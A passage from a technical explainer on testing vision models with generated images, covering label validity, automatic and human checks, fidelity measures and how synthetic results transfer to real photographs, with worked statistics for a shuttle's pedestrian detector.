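Diffusion models can follow label maps too, with an addition called ControlNet. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) uses a ControlNet to produce driving scenes for testing an object detector. ControlNet copies parts of a trained diffusion model, trains the copy on images paired with maps, and adds the copy's output to that of the original, which stays unchanged. In simplified form, each layer computes F(z) + γ × G(z, c), where z is the unfinished image, F the original layer, G the added one, c the map and γ the strength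 of control. At γ = 0 the map has no effect, and larger values make the image follow it more closely. This method still needs paired training examples, and it can control only what those examples cover.

### Generating from a text prompt

A tester can also give a diffusion model a prompt such as "a pedestrian in a dark coat on a foggy street at night". This needs no 3D models or maps, and the tester can name almost any background or material. The label is the word "pedestrian" from the prompt, so it is wrong if the generated picture doesn't contain one. The label also doesn't give the pedestrian's position, so a team testing a detector has to add the boxes afterwards. The tester can't control the scene exactly with a prompt, and asking for a distant pedestrian could produce one at 20 metres or at 60.

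Recent image models still make such mistakes. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated and edited pictures with FLUX.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image for *SABRE*, a test of vision-language models. They warn that generators may leave out requested objects, produce the wrong number of them or alter unrelated parts of the picture. When a prompt asks for an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs, human reviewers therefore count the parts in the finished picture and use that number as the correct answer. They reject pictures of many objects if some have merged or are too hidden to count. For questions about position, they check that the relevant object or layer is visible and that the viewer can tell which way the scene faces.

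### Editing an existing image

If the tester starts with a labelled photograph and changes one thing, most of the picture stays real and the label is usually still correct. For example, the tester could change a photograph of a pedestrian from noon to night, and the original bounding box would still fit as long as the pedestrian had not moved.

In one example from *SABRE*, an image model gets a picture of a busy warehouse and an instruction to replace a roll of masking tape with a bagel and leave everything else unchanged. Lan and colleagues report that such edits to a whole image are often unreliable, especially for a small object in a crowded scene. The change may not appear, parts of the old object may remain, or other objects may change. Changing a distant pedestrian's coat is an edit of this kind.

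A mask limits the damage an edit can do by marking which pixels may change. In *SABRE*, a reviewer who finds a defect draws a box around it, and the software sends only that patch and a little of its surroundings to the image model. It then blends the result into the picture using a mask A, so that each new pixel is A × repaired + (1 − A) × original. The mask is 1 in the middle of the patch and falls smoothly towards 0 at the edge to avoid a visible seam, and pixels where it is 0 keep their original values.

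Masks work better for changing a coat than for turning day into night, which affects every pixel. An object can also affect the image outside its mask. For example, if the team replaces a pedestrian with a taller one, the original pedestrian's shadow may remain on the pavement.

### Replacing an attribute in a causal generative model

In their X-ray study, Stammel and colleagues use a generator based on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE pairs an encoder, which compresses an image into a set of numbers called latent variables, with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. They train the generator on X-rays and the scanner type and recorded sex for each one.

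To produce a counterfactual image, the model first infers the latent variables of a real X-ray. The software then replaces the recorded scanner with another and decodes a new image using the same latent variables. The latent variables are meant to carry the patient's anatomy, and the scanner setting is meant to control the look of the image. The new image keeps the original X-ray's label, pneumonia or no pneumonia.

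The tester can change only attributes recorded in the training data, and the generator needs examples of each level of those attributes. Stammel and colleagues included images from the target scanners but did not need disease labels for them. A clinic with many images from a new scanner, but without disease labels for them, might therefore be able to use this method even if it could not run an ordinary test.

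The result depends on the researchers' assumed causal graph, in which scanner and recorded sex both influence the X-ray, with no other causal relationship between them. If a hospital used one scanner mainly for its sickest patients, the generator could learn signs of illness as part of that scanner's look and add them to a healthy patient's X-ray. Stammel and colleagues claim only that the method largely preserves anatomy. Their generator is trained without disease labels, so its training does not specifically preserve the small shadow on which a diagnosis may depend.

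### Control, realism and entanglement

Methods that give the tester more control tend to produce less realistic images. A rendering engine follows its settings exactly, but its scenes contain only what somebody has modelled. A generative model trained on many photographs can produce convincing skin, rain or tarmac, but it also fills in whatever the tester left open and may depart from what the tester specified.

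Many generators have a setting that trades one quality for another, such as the guidance scale in text-guided diffusion models. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that a high guidance scale keeps the image close to the prompt but reduces variety and can lower image quality. They used a value of 3.5 to create their starting images and 1.4 to alter them.

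*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies truncation, which keeps a generator's latent variables close to their average and so makes its images more typical. Two assessors, who did not know how each image had been made, judged altered handwritten digits that had changed a classifier's answer. They accepted 11 of 25 (44%) as valid examples of the original digit with no truncation, and 80% at the best setting. The samples are small. A robustness test also needs some untypical images, so the setting that produces the most valid images is not necessarily the best for finding weaknesses.

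Entanglement occurs when a tester asks a generator for one change and it also changes something else. It often comes from correlations in the training pictures. If most night photographs show wet streets and dark coats, asking for a night scene may also add rain and change people's clothes. The shuttle team then couldn't separate the effect of darkness from the effect of the coat, the same problem it would have with collected photographs.

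Some generators are designed to prevent this. MUNIT, one of several image-translation networks that Attaoui and colleagues describe, stores an image as two codes, one for content, such as the road layout and pedestrians, and one for style, such as night or bad weather. It can then combine the content of one picture with the style of another. The network has to learn this separation, so a tester still needs to check it.

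Weissl and colleagues measure unwanted changes with an escape ratio. One classifier they test predicts 40 attributes of a face, such as glasses, a hat or a smile. They alter a picture until the prediction for one attribute flips. The escape ratio is the share of the other 39 predictions that also flip, so if three do, it is about 8%. Because the predictions come from the model under test, a flip may mean that the attribute changed in the picture or only that the prediction is wrong. Testers can also look for entanglement with analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a measurement among its possible causes.

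### Label validity

Label validity means that a generated image shows what its label and condition describe. For the shuttle, an image labelled as a distant pedestrian on a foggy night must show a pedestrian in the right place, far away, in fog and darkness. The image can look artificial and still be valid, but it is invalid if the pedestrian is missing, however realistic the street looks.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes between whether an image is valid and whether it preserves its label. An image is valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it some label from the task, such as one of the ten digits. It preserves its label if that is also the label the tester expected. If a generator distorts a 5 into a clear 1, the image is valid but its expected label, 5, is wrong.

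They ran five generators against classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, and collected the images for which the classifier's answer differed from the expected label. They then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform to judge the images, with two people judging each one. Each person either chose a class for the image or said that it fit none of the task's classes. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, to catch people who were not paying attention.

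For handwritten digits, the assessors judged 96% of the images valid on average. For house numbers the figure was about 15 points lower, and only 38% of the valid images kept their label, so most of the supposed failures were correct answers for images whose digit had changed. The worst combination came from Sinvad, a generator that alters latent variables. The assessors accepted 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the expected digit. These percentages probably overstate the generators' performance, because they leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed, including between a quarter and a third of the house numbers.

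Precise control over the images did not prevent wrong labels. DeepJanus, another of the five, represents a digit as a vector drawing and moves its control points, much as a rendering engine moves objects. It preserved 93% of the labels on handwritten digits but only 9% on house numbers. The control points are not a nuisance factor, because they determine the digit's shape and the label depends on that shape.

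Maryam and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 assessors. Their software starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and keeps altering the image's latent variables until the classifier's answer changes. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, with the smaller of two step sizes.

| Images | Recorded failures | Valid | Valid with label preserved |
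|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 71 | 70 | 65 |

In total, assessors confirmed 154 of the 345 failures, or 45%. With the larger step, they confirmed 162 of 429, or 38%. The share fell to 4 of 95 for house numbers but rose to 46 of 87 for teddy bears. Images on which the assessors disagreed do not count as valid here, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

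These numbers come from images that a search selected because they changed the classifier's answer, which can happen when the object itself has changed. They are therefore not evidence that Stable Diffusion gets more than half of all its images wrong. The assessors also judged only the object, so the error rate for fog or distance may be different.

### Why a few bad labels can dominate the failures

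Suppose the shuttle team generates 10,000 pictures and 5% of them do not match their labels. The detector errs on 4% of the 9,500 valid pictures, which gives 380 failures. If the team also counts all 500 mismatched pictures as detector errors, the total rises to 880, and about 57% of those failures come from the generator. The team would then report an error rate of 8.8% for a detector whose real rate is 4%.

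If b is the share of bad images and e is the model's error rate on valid ones, the share of failures caused by the generator is b / (b + (1 − b) × e). When 5% of the images are bad, a better detector that errs on only 1% of valid images raises that share to 84%. A generator that is reliable enough for testing one model may therefore be too unreliable for testing a more accurate one.

Reviewing the failures can remove most of the false ones. If people looked at all 880 failures and caught 450 of the 500 bad images, only 50 of the remaining 430, or 12%, would be false. However, some bad images make a model look better. If the generator leaves out the fog, the detector may find the pedestrian easily, and the picture counts as a success in fog. A team that reviews only failures will miss these images.

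### ImageNet-D and what followed

The arithmetic matters most for test sets made up entirely of images that models get wrong. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and influential test set of this kind, generated with Stable Diffusion. The prompts combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, as in "A backpack in the wheat field" or "A knitted backpack". Each image's label was the object named in its prompt.

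The unfiltered images were easy to recognize. CLIP, a vision-language model that judges how well a caption fits a picture, recognized the object in about 94% to 96% of them, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50, used as surrogates for future models, all got wrong.

This kind of selection favours images with bad labels. All four surrogate models will misclassify only a small share of valid images, but nearly any model will be marked wrong on an image labelled "backpack" that doesn't contain one. In the formula above, e becomes the share of valid images that all four surrogates get wrong, which is smaller than the error rate of any single model. If e were 1% and 5% of the images had bad labels, 84% of the selected images would have bad labels.

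Zhang and colleagues therefore had graduate students check the images first, followed by 679 crowdworkers in 1,540 labelling tasks, with 91% agreement. The workers could accept an image if they recognized the object or if the thing shown could serve the same purpose. This rule is rather generous, because something that could serve as a ladle may still look more like a bowl. The final set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 573 the material and 498 the texture.

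| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

None of these four models was a surrogate, so the selected images were hard for other models too. MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model that answers in words, had an easier task. It chose between the correct object and one wrong answer, so guessing would have given it 50%. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a model fails on unusual backgrounds. For CLIP, the results before selection come closer to such an estimate. They show errors on only 4% to 6% of the images, and some of those errors may have been the generator's rather than CLIP's.

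Zhang and colleagues also report that as they added surrogate models, accuracy fell for models that were not surrogates, though more slowly after the fourth surrogate. They take this as a sign that models share weaknesses. But they describe this step as coming before the human check, and wrong labels would produce the same trend. Accuracy on the checked images is better evidence of shared weaknesses.

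*SABRE* follows the same sequence of generating, filtering and checking, but uses edits as well as prompts. Its main test set has 600 images and 1,000 questions about oddities such as a bagel in place of a roll of tape, or a mug with a furry surface. The software keeps the questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash gets wrong. Lan and colleagues note that this filter selects for difficulty, not validity, because a wrong answer may come from a failed edit or an ambiguous question, so people check every picture that passes. On the finished set, six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had average scores between 17.8% and 31.3%. These scores are again unsuitable as general error rates because of the filter.

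### Human and automatic checks

Human review is slow, so a team with thousands of images per condition will want software to do some of it. One approach is to train an autoencoder on the same pictures as the model under test. The autoencoder reconstructs images well if they resemble those pictures and badly if they don't, so the software rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. Riccio and Tonella found that two such validators agreed with their human assessors in 78% of cases.

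The disagreements are more worrying than that average suggests. One generator produced handwritten digits with small grey marks on the usually black background. People accepted 75 of these images and rejected 18, but one of the validators rejected 65 of the 75 and accepted all 18 that people had rejected. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people described as showing no real object. The autoencoder had learned local patterns well enough to rebuild even a meaningless patchwork of them. Neither validator checks the label, so an image labelled 5 passes even if it now looks like a clean 1.

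Another disadvantage of such validators is that they reject images that differ from the training data, while a robustness test is supposed to include scenes that the training data lacked. If the shuttle's detector was trained on pictures from a sunny summer, a validator trained on the same pictures may discard images of foggy nights because of the fog.

Scores that compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones do not reliably show whether the labels are still right. *TestifAI* uses one called KID, which measures how far the statistics of altered images have moved from those of the originals. The paper gives examples of two groups of images that had the same KID score, even though people could identify the objects in only one of them.

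A vision-language model can check the content more directly by answering questions about each picture. For edited pictures, *SABRE* uses four questions: whether the old object is visible before the edit, whether it is visible after, and the same two questions about the new object. The expected answers are yes, no, no and yes, so a failed edit or a leftover object should produce an unexpected answer.

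Such a checker can also do badly on the same four questions. Reviewers had confirmed that the edits in *SABRE*'s unexpected-object pictures were successful, but when the six vision-language models were asked whether the old object was still visible, they correctly answered no in only 0% to 33% of cases. As checkers, they would have wrongly rejected most of these pictures. The error rate on ordinary edits should be much lower, because this set consists of small objects in crowded scenes that had already misled one model. Still, the results suggest that these checkers are weakest on surprising pictures, which are often the ones a tester wants to keep.

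A checker can also share the weaknesses of the model under test. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of 100 pictures of foggy nights. If the checker misses 15 of the same 20 pedestrians and removes those pictures as invalid, 5 misses remain in 85 pictures, and the detector's miss rate appears to be about 6% instead of 20%. The problem is worst when the model under test is also the checker. Weissl and colleagues accept a starting image of an object or a driving scene only if the model under test still detects the requested class. This is convenient for finding small changes that cause a failure, but it excludes every scene that the model gets wrong before any changes are made.

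Giving the checker information that the detector lacks can reduce the overlap. If a picture was made by adding fog, the checker could compare it with the clear version or look at an enlarged crop around the spot where the pedestrian should be. *SABRE*'s reviewers similarly see the images before and after an edit side by side, with a description of where to look.

People make mistakes too, and they can't decide how to label some pictures. Weissl and colleagues therefore let assessors answer "unsure" and report the share of such answers as an ambiguity score. They also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often assessors agree than they would by chance. A high ambiguity score for one condition may mean that the generator has made the fog too thick, or just that distant pedestrians are hard to see in that condition. In the second case, the picture may still belong in the test.

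Not every image needs a human reviewer. In *DiffGAN* (2024), experts judge a sample, and the researchers use bootstrapping to estimate the valid share of the whole set. They repeatedly resample the judged images with replacement and record how much the valid share varies. If the shuttle team checked 200 of 3,600 pictures at random and found 190 valid, it would estimate 95%, with a likely range of about 92% to 98%. But 200 pictures spread over 36 conditions leave only five or six for each, and the ten invalid ones might all show foggy nights. The team would do better to sample each condition separately, include successes as well as failures, and check more pictures where the first few look doubtful.

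## Whether results on synthetic images hold for real ones

A synthetic test can mislead even when every label is right. For *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017), Le, Baydin and colleagues wrote software that generates Captchas, the distorted words that websites make visitors type to prove they are human, and trained neural networks to read them. On new images from the same software, the network for Wikipedia's Captchas read 93.6% correctly and the one for Facebook's read 91.0%. Each network failed on practically all of 500 real Captchas from its site. Even changes that people can hardly see caused failures. Changing the letter spacing in the generated Wikipedia images by one pixel lowered the score to 65.2%, and adding a little random noise lowered it to 24.0%.

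Those networks were trained on images from the same generator used to test them, which inflated their scores. If the shuttle's detector was trained on real photographs, the test could instead underestimate its performance, because synthetic images may be harder for it than real ones. The team therefore has to measure transfer, the degree to which results on synthetic images hold for real ones. The most direct way is a paired test, in which the team makes a synthetic version of each real image in a set, runs the detector on both versions and compares the results.

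### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a synthetic image matches a real one of the same scene, and an image can match in one respect but not in another. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four kinds. Let x be the synthetic image, f the model under test and f(x) its output. Let RW be the set of real images that fit the same description of the scene. The synthetic image has a given kind of fidelity if at least one image r in RW meets the condition for that kind in the table. Each D is a distance measure, and each ε is the largest distance the tester accepts.

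| Fidelity | What has to match | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input value | The pixels | D_in(x, r) ≤ ε_in |
| Latent feature | The values inside chosen layers of the network | D_lf(f_l(x), f_l(r)) ≤ ε_lf for every chosen layer l |
| Output value | The model's outputs | D_out(f(x), f(r)) ≤ ε_out |
| Safety-aware | The parts of the output that matter for safety | S(f(x)) = S(f(r)) |

The function S first translates the model's output into a description of the scene, such as "near pedestrian: yes, far pedestrian: no", and then keeps only the items that would be dangerous to get wrong. A scene might contain one pedestrian at 10 metres and another at 200 metres, too far away to matter to a slow bus. If the detector finds the near pedestrian in both the real and synthetic pictures but the far one only in the real picture, the outputs differ, yet the synthetic picture still has safety-aware fidelity.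 The synthetic picture also has this fidelity if the detector misses the near pedestrian in both pictures, because the synthetic test would then have revealed a real danger.

Input value fidelity is the only kind of fidelity that doesn't depend on the model under test, but a lemma by Cheng and colleagues shows that what it guarantees about a model's output depends on how robust the model is. Suppose the model is robust around the synthetic image up to a distance ε_r, meaning that any image closer than ε_r changes the output by less than ε_out. If a real image of the scene lies within that distance, its output must be within ε_out of the synthetic image's output. If the nearest real image is further away, the lemma guarantees nothing about its output, however realistic the synthetic image looks.

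The lemma is correct but rarely applies, because its bound covers differences of only a few steps per pixel value, and a generated image usually differs from any photograph by far more. Matching latent features doesn't guarantee matching outputs either, so the team has to compare the outputs directly.

All four definitions require only one matching real image. Nobody can collect all of RW, so in practice testers look for a match among the photographs they have. This is conservative, because a closer match may exist elsewhere. Since one match is enough, safety-aware fidelity shows that a failure can happen in reality, but not how often. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of the real pictures of a scene and in every synthetic one, each synthetic picture has a real counterpart with the same dangerous mistake, so all of them count as faithful.

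### Calibrating a generator

Testers can sometimes improve fidelity by adjusting the generator's settings, which Cheng and colleagues call calibration. They took 90 photographs from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and made three synthetic versions of each. For the first, they restyled the photograph to look like CARLA, a driving simulator. For the other two, they used ControlNet to generate a new picture, once from the photograph's edges and once from a map of distances. They paired each version with its photograph, ran three standard detectors on the pairs, and counted inconsistent predictions, meaning objects that a detector found in only one picture of a pair. They left out small objects, assuming they were too far away to matter, and admit that this oversimplifies a real safety analysis.

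For each detector and generator, contrast, brightness and sharpness were each set to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the original, which makes 125 combinations. The table gives the number of inconsistent predictions at the best and worst settings.

| Detector | CARLA style | From edges | From distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
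| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

In most cases, the choice of generator mattered much more than its settings, but the effects of both varied by detector. Drawing from edges was almost as good as the CARLA style for SSD300 but about twice as bad for FCOS. With the CARLA style, FCOS was most consistent when the contrast was raised to 1.2, and SSD300 when it was lowered to 0.8. A generator therefore has no single level of safety-aware fidelity that applies to every detector. If the shuttle team retrains its detector, it should measure the fidelity again.

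The gain from calibration is hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues compare the best setting with the worst, not with the unadjusted pictures. Even the best setting left more than one inconsistent prediction per pair. They also used the same 90 pairs to choose the settings and to score them. With 125 settings to choose from, the best one probably scored well partly by luck, and its advantage may shrink on new pictures.

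In a further experiment, ChatGPT described the KITTI photographs in words and DALL-E 3, an image generator, drew new pictures from the descriptions. The researchers could not easily control how many vehicles appeared or where. This kept them from matching each object to its counterpart, so they compared only the rate at which detectors missed nearby objects. That comparison can show whether the two sets of pictures are about equally hard, but not whether a detector fails in the same scenes in both sets.

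### Measures of agreement

Paired tests produce two lists of scores, one from real images and one from synthetic images, and researchers compare them in several ways. Suppose the shuttle team is choosing between four detectors. It measures how many percentage points each detector loses in real fog and compares this with the loss on foggy images from two generators.

| Detector | Loss in real fog | First generator | Second generator |
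|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 4 | 8 |

The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between the two lists. It is 1 for the first generator and 0.6 for the second. Kendall's tau compares the rankings. It is the number of detector pairs that the two lists rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With four detectors there are six pairs, and tau is 1 for the first generator and 0.33 for the second. Agreement in direction, the share of cases in which both losses have the same sign, is 100% for both generators. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the synthetic and the real loss, is 4 points for the first generator and 3 for the second.

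If the team only wants to find the most robust detector, the first generator is ideal. But if a detector may lose no more than 5 points in fog, all four would pass on the first generator's images, including C and D, which lose 8 and 11 points in real fog. Tests on the second generator's images would correctly show which detectors meet the limit, despite the poorer correlation.

Published studies of transfer report the correlation between synthetic and real results either across detectors or across pictures for a single detector, and neither correlation implies the other. Correlation across detectors helps a team choose one, while correlation across pictures helps it find the scenes where a particular detector fails.

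### Street scenes

In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021), Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues from the Fraunhofer research institutes, Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD measured correlation across pictures. They took the 500 validation photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and made a synthetic version of each by feeding its label map to a GAN that turns label maps into video. A segmentation network then labelled the pixels of both the real and synthetic images.

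Scores on the real and synthetic pictures had a correlation of about 0.7 for cars and for people. For the mean score over all classes in a picture, the correlation was only 0.403, and it was 0.457 in a larger set of 15,000 pictures for which software had drawn the label maps. A straight-line prediction from the synthetic mean scores would therefore account for only 16% to 21% of the variation in the real ones (the square of the correlation). The synthetic twin was thus a fair guide to how well the network would find cars and people in a real picture, but a poor guide to its overall score on that picture.

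A network can score similarly on real and synthetic pictures but make different mistakes on them. Rosenzweig and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether a piece of the network's output came from a real or a synthetic picture. Instead of the picture, the classifier was given 35 measurements of each region the network had marked out, such as its size and how uncertain the network was along its edge. It could easily tell the two apart, and did even better when given only regions that the network had got completely wrong. Its accuracy was no lower for classes with similar real and synthetic scores. A matching detection rate in real and synthetic fog would therefore not prove that the shuttle team's detector misses the same pedestrians in both.

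*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) measured the correlation between scores on synthetic images and scores on real photographs across 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes. A ControlNet, also trained on Cityscapes, generated the synthetic images from Cityscapes label maps and prompts that ended in "night", "fog", "rain", "snow" or "india". Each network was then scored on these images and on real photographs of the same kind. The two sets were not paired, because the real photographs showed other streets.

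| Real photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL, a larger version | Score for people only (version 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Part of this correlation arises because some networks are better in general, so Loiseau and colleagues compared these figures with a baseline, the correlation between networks' scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs and their scores in the new conditions. At night, the correlation for synthetic pictures was more than twice the baseline. In fog, the baseline was 0.78. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not improve on it, but those from SDXL did. An older simulator that adds fog to photographs according to physical laws reached 0.82.

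The correlations for single classes are lower and vary much more. For people, the class the shuttle team cares about, the correlation in rain was 0.52. For bicycles in India it was −0.16, perhaps because few appear in those photographs. Many of the 40 networks are also closely related, including eight versions of one design, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent networks would.

The synthetic night images predicted real results far better than the brightness corruption that Agnihotri and colleagues tested, although the two studies used different networks. Loiseau and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a first step, to rank networks and discard weak prototypes before paying for real tests. A correlation across models supports that use, but it does not establish that a network scoring 60% on synthetic nights would score 60% on real ones.

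### Scanners in hospitals

Stammel and colleagues report all four measures of agreement in their X-ray study. Besides the change of X-ray scanner described earlier, they tested a change in the patient's recorded sex, both changes at once, and a change of scanner in mammography, where the task was to judge breast density. The table compares changes in score on counterfactual images with changes on real ones. For the X-rays, the researchers matched the real test images to the originals by age group and how many patients had pneumonia.

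| Change | Correlation | Best simple corruption | Kendall's tau | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 0.53 | 96% |

The counterfactual images did better than the simple corruptions in every row, but a high correlation in the first row can come from the direction of the switch between scanners alone. That row covers 18 classifiers. Performance fell for the nine switched from IDC to Philips images and rose for the nine switched the other way. A test that captures only this difference will produce two separate clusters of points, which give a high correlation even if the test can't rank the classifiers within each cluster.

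With 18 classifiers there are 153 pairs, and 81 of them combine one classifier from each cluster. Suppose every classifier lost precision on one scanner and gained on the other. A test that predicted only these directions correctly, and ranked the classifiers within each cluster at random, would have a Kendall's tau of about 81/153, or 0.53. The measured value was 0.49. This is good evidence that counterfactual images can distinguish a harmful change of scanner from a harmless one, but not that they can pick the most robust of nine classifiers for a hospital about to buy a particular scanner.

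The counterfactual images did not always have the smallest absolute error. For the switch to Philips, they were off by 0.017 on average (on a scale where 1 is perfect average precision), compared with 0.041 for the best corruption. For the switch to IDC, blurring was off by 0.031 and the counterfactual images by 0.032, although none of the corruptions predicted that the classifiers would improve. In mammography, the counterfactual images predicted a drop in almost every case but made it too small, especially for the Senograph 2000D scanner, so a hospital that relied on the predicted size would have been too optimistic.

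### Rebuilding simulated scenes

A paired test can also start with synthetic images and recreate them as real photographs. *3DB* (2021) presents software that renders objects in chosen positions, backgrounds and light to find where a classifier fails. To check the results, the researchers modelled a real studio room in 3D and collected physical objects for which they had 3D models. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that a ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then rebuilt these scenes in the room and photographed them, using a phone app to help line up the camera.

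The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. This is a strong result, because half of the chosen scenes were failures and a simulation unrelated to reality would have agreed about 50% of the time. Agreement was higher for objects made of simple materials, such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal, than for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, which are harder to render. A small room with scanned objects and hand-tuned surfaces is about the easiest case for a renderer, so agreement would probably be lower for a wet street with headlights and fog.

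Lan and colleagues ran a much smaller check to find out whether low scores on their *SABRE* benchmark came from flaws in the generated images. They made 20 test cases by editing real photographs to give objects an unusual number of parts, as they had done with generated images. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the parts correctly in 6 of them (30%), compared with 26 of 100 generated cases. The researchers take this as a sign that generated images are not the main cause of the difficulty.

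Twenty cases can't establish that real photographs are as hard as generated ones. With 6 correct answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%, so real photographs might be twice as easy. The same editing model altered both the real and the generated images, so a flaw in its edits would affect both groups. Gemini 3.5 Flash also filtered the generated cases, which makes its score on them a poor basis for comparison. The control rules out little beyond a very large difference, such as one where a model nearly always succeeds on real photographs.

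### Correcting a synthetic estimate with real pairs

If a team has some real pairs and many more synthetic pictures, it can use the pairs to correct the synthetic result with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its original form, the method combines many model predictions with a smaller number of human labels. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots, with simulated trials in place of the predictions and real trials in place of the labels.

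Suppose the shuttle team has 400 pairs of pictures of pedestrians, with these results:

| | Fails on synthetic picture | Succeeds on synthetic picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on real picture** | 18 | 2 |
| **Succeeds on real picture** | 6 | 374 |

The detector fails on 20 real pictures (5%) and 24 synthetic ones (6%). The team also generates 10,000 more synthetic pictures, and the detector fails on 6% of them. Using only these extra pictures would give a precise estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% margin of about ±0.5 points, but it would be biased upward because the synthetic pictures are slightly too hard.

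The corrected failure rate is the failure rate on the further synthetic pictures plus the average difference, real minus synthetic, over the 400 pairs. The difference is +1 for the 2 pairs where only the real picture fails, −1 for the 6 where only the synthetic one fails, and 0 for the rest. The average is (2 − 6)/400, or −1 percentage point, so the corrected failure rate is 6% − 1% = 5%.

To calculate the uncertainty, the team divides the variance of the differences, 8/400 − 0.01² = 0.0199, by the 400 pairs, and the variance of the synthetic failures, 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, by 10,000. The two results add up to about 0.0000554. The square root of that is 0.0074, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±1.5 points. The 400 real pictures alone would also give an estimate of 5%, but with a margin of ±2.1 points. To reach ±1.5 without synthetic pictures, the team would need about 860 real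 ones.

The gain depends on whether the detector fails on the same scenes in both versions. Suppose it still fails on 20 real and 24 synthetic pictures, but only 6 of the failures are shared. Then 14 pairs have a difference of +1 and 18 have −1. The average is still −1 point and the estimate is still 5%, but the variance of the differences is four times as large and the margin grows to ±2.8 points, which is wider than it would be without the synthetic pictures. With these totals, the synthetic pictures help only if at least 13 failures are shared.

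A simple agreement rate would do little to reveal this. With 18 shared failures, the two versions agree in 98% of pairs, and with 6 they agree in 92%. Even if the failures were unrelated, the versions would agree in about 90% of pairs, because the detector usually succeeds. When failures are rare, testers should look at how many are shared.

Generating more pictures doesn't help much either. Even an unlimited number would reduce the margin in the first case only from 1.46 to 1.38 points, because the differences in the 400 pairs account for nearly all the uncertainty.

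Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm that picks up objects. In one experiment, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. With 60 real trials and 700 extra simulations, the confidence interval was about 14% narrower than with the real trials alone, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. In another experiment, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. In a third, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations brought no benefit. Their method for computing the margins is more cautious than the one above and remains valid for small samples. The shuttle team would benefit from using it, since they have only 20 failures.

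The method assumes that the pairs and the further synthetic pictures come from the same domain, with each condition as common in one as in the other. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw all the scenes together and choose at random which ones get a real test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this for robot tests, recreating real scenes in software as clouds of soft coloured blobs. Badithela and colleagues could not fully do so. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took over 2,100 extra virtual ones from another collection, after removing those unlike anything in the real set. Their intervals are guaranteed only to the extent that the two groups of objects are alike.

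Some researchers want to replace hand-built simulators with video world models, which generate the next frames of a video from the previous frames and the actions of a robot or car. These models need no 3D modelling, and a tester can start a scene from a picture or a sentence. Badithela and colleagues warn that they can still hallucinate and have difficulty reproducing how objects really move. They leave measuring the correlation in paired tests to future work. The correction above would work with a video world model, as with any other simulator, only if failures in the simulation coincide with real ones often enough.

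### Relying on transfer where there are no real images

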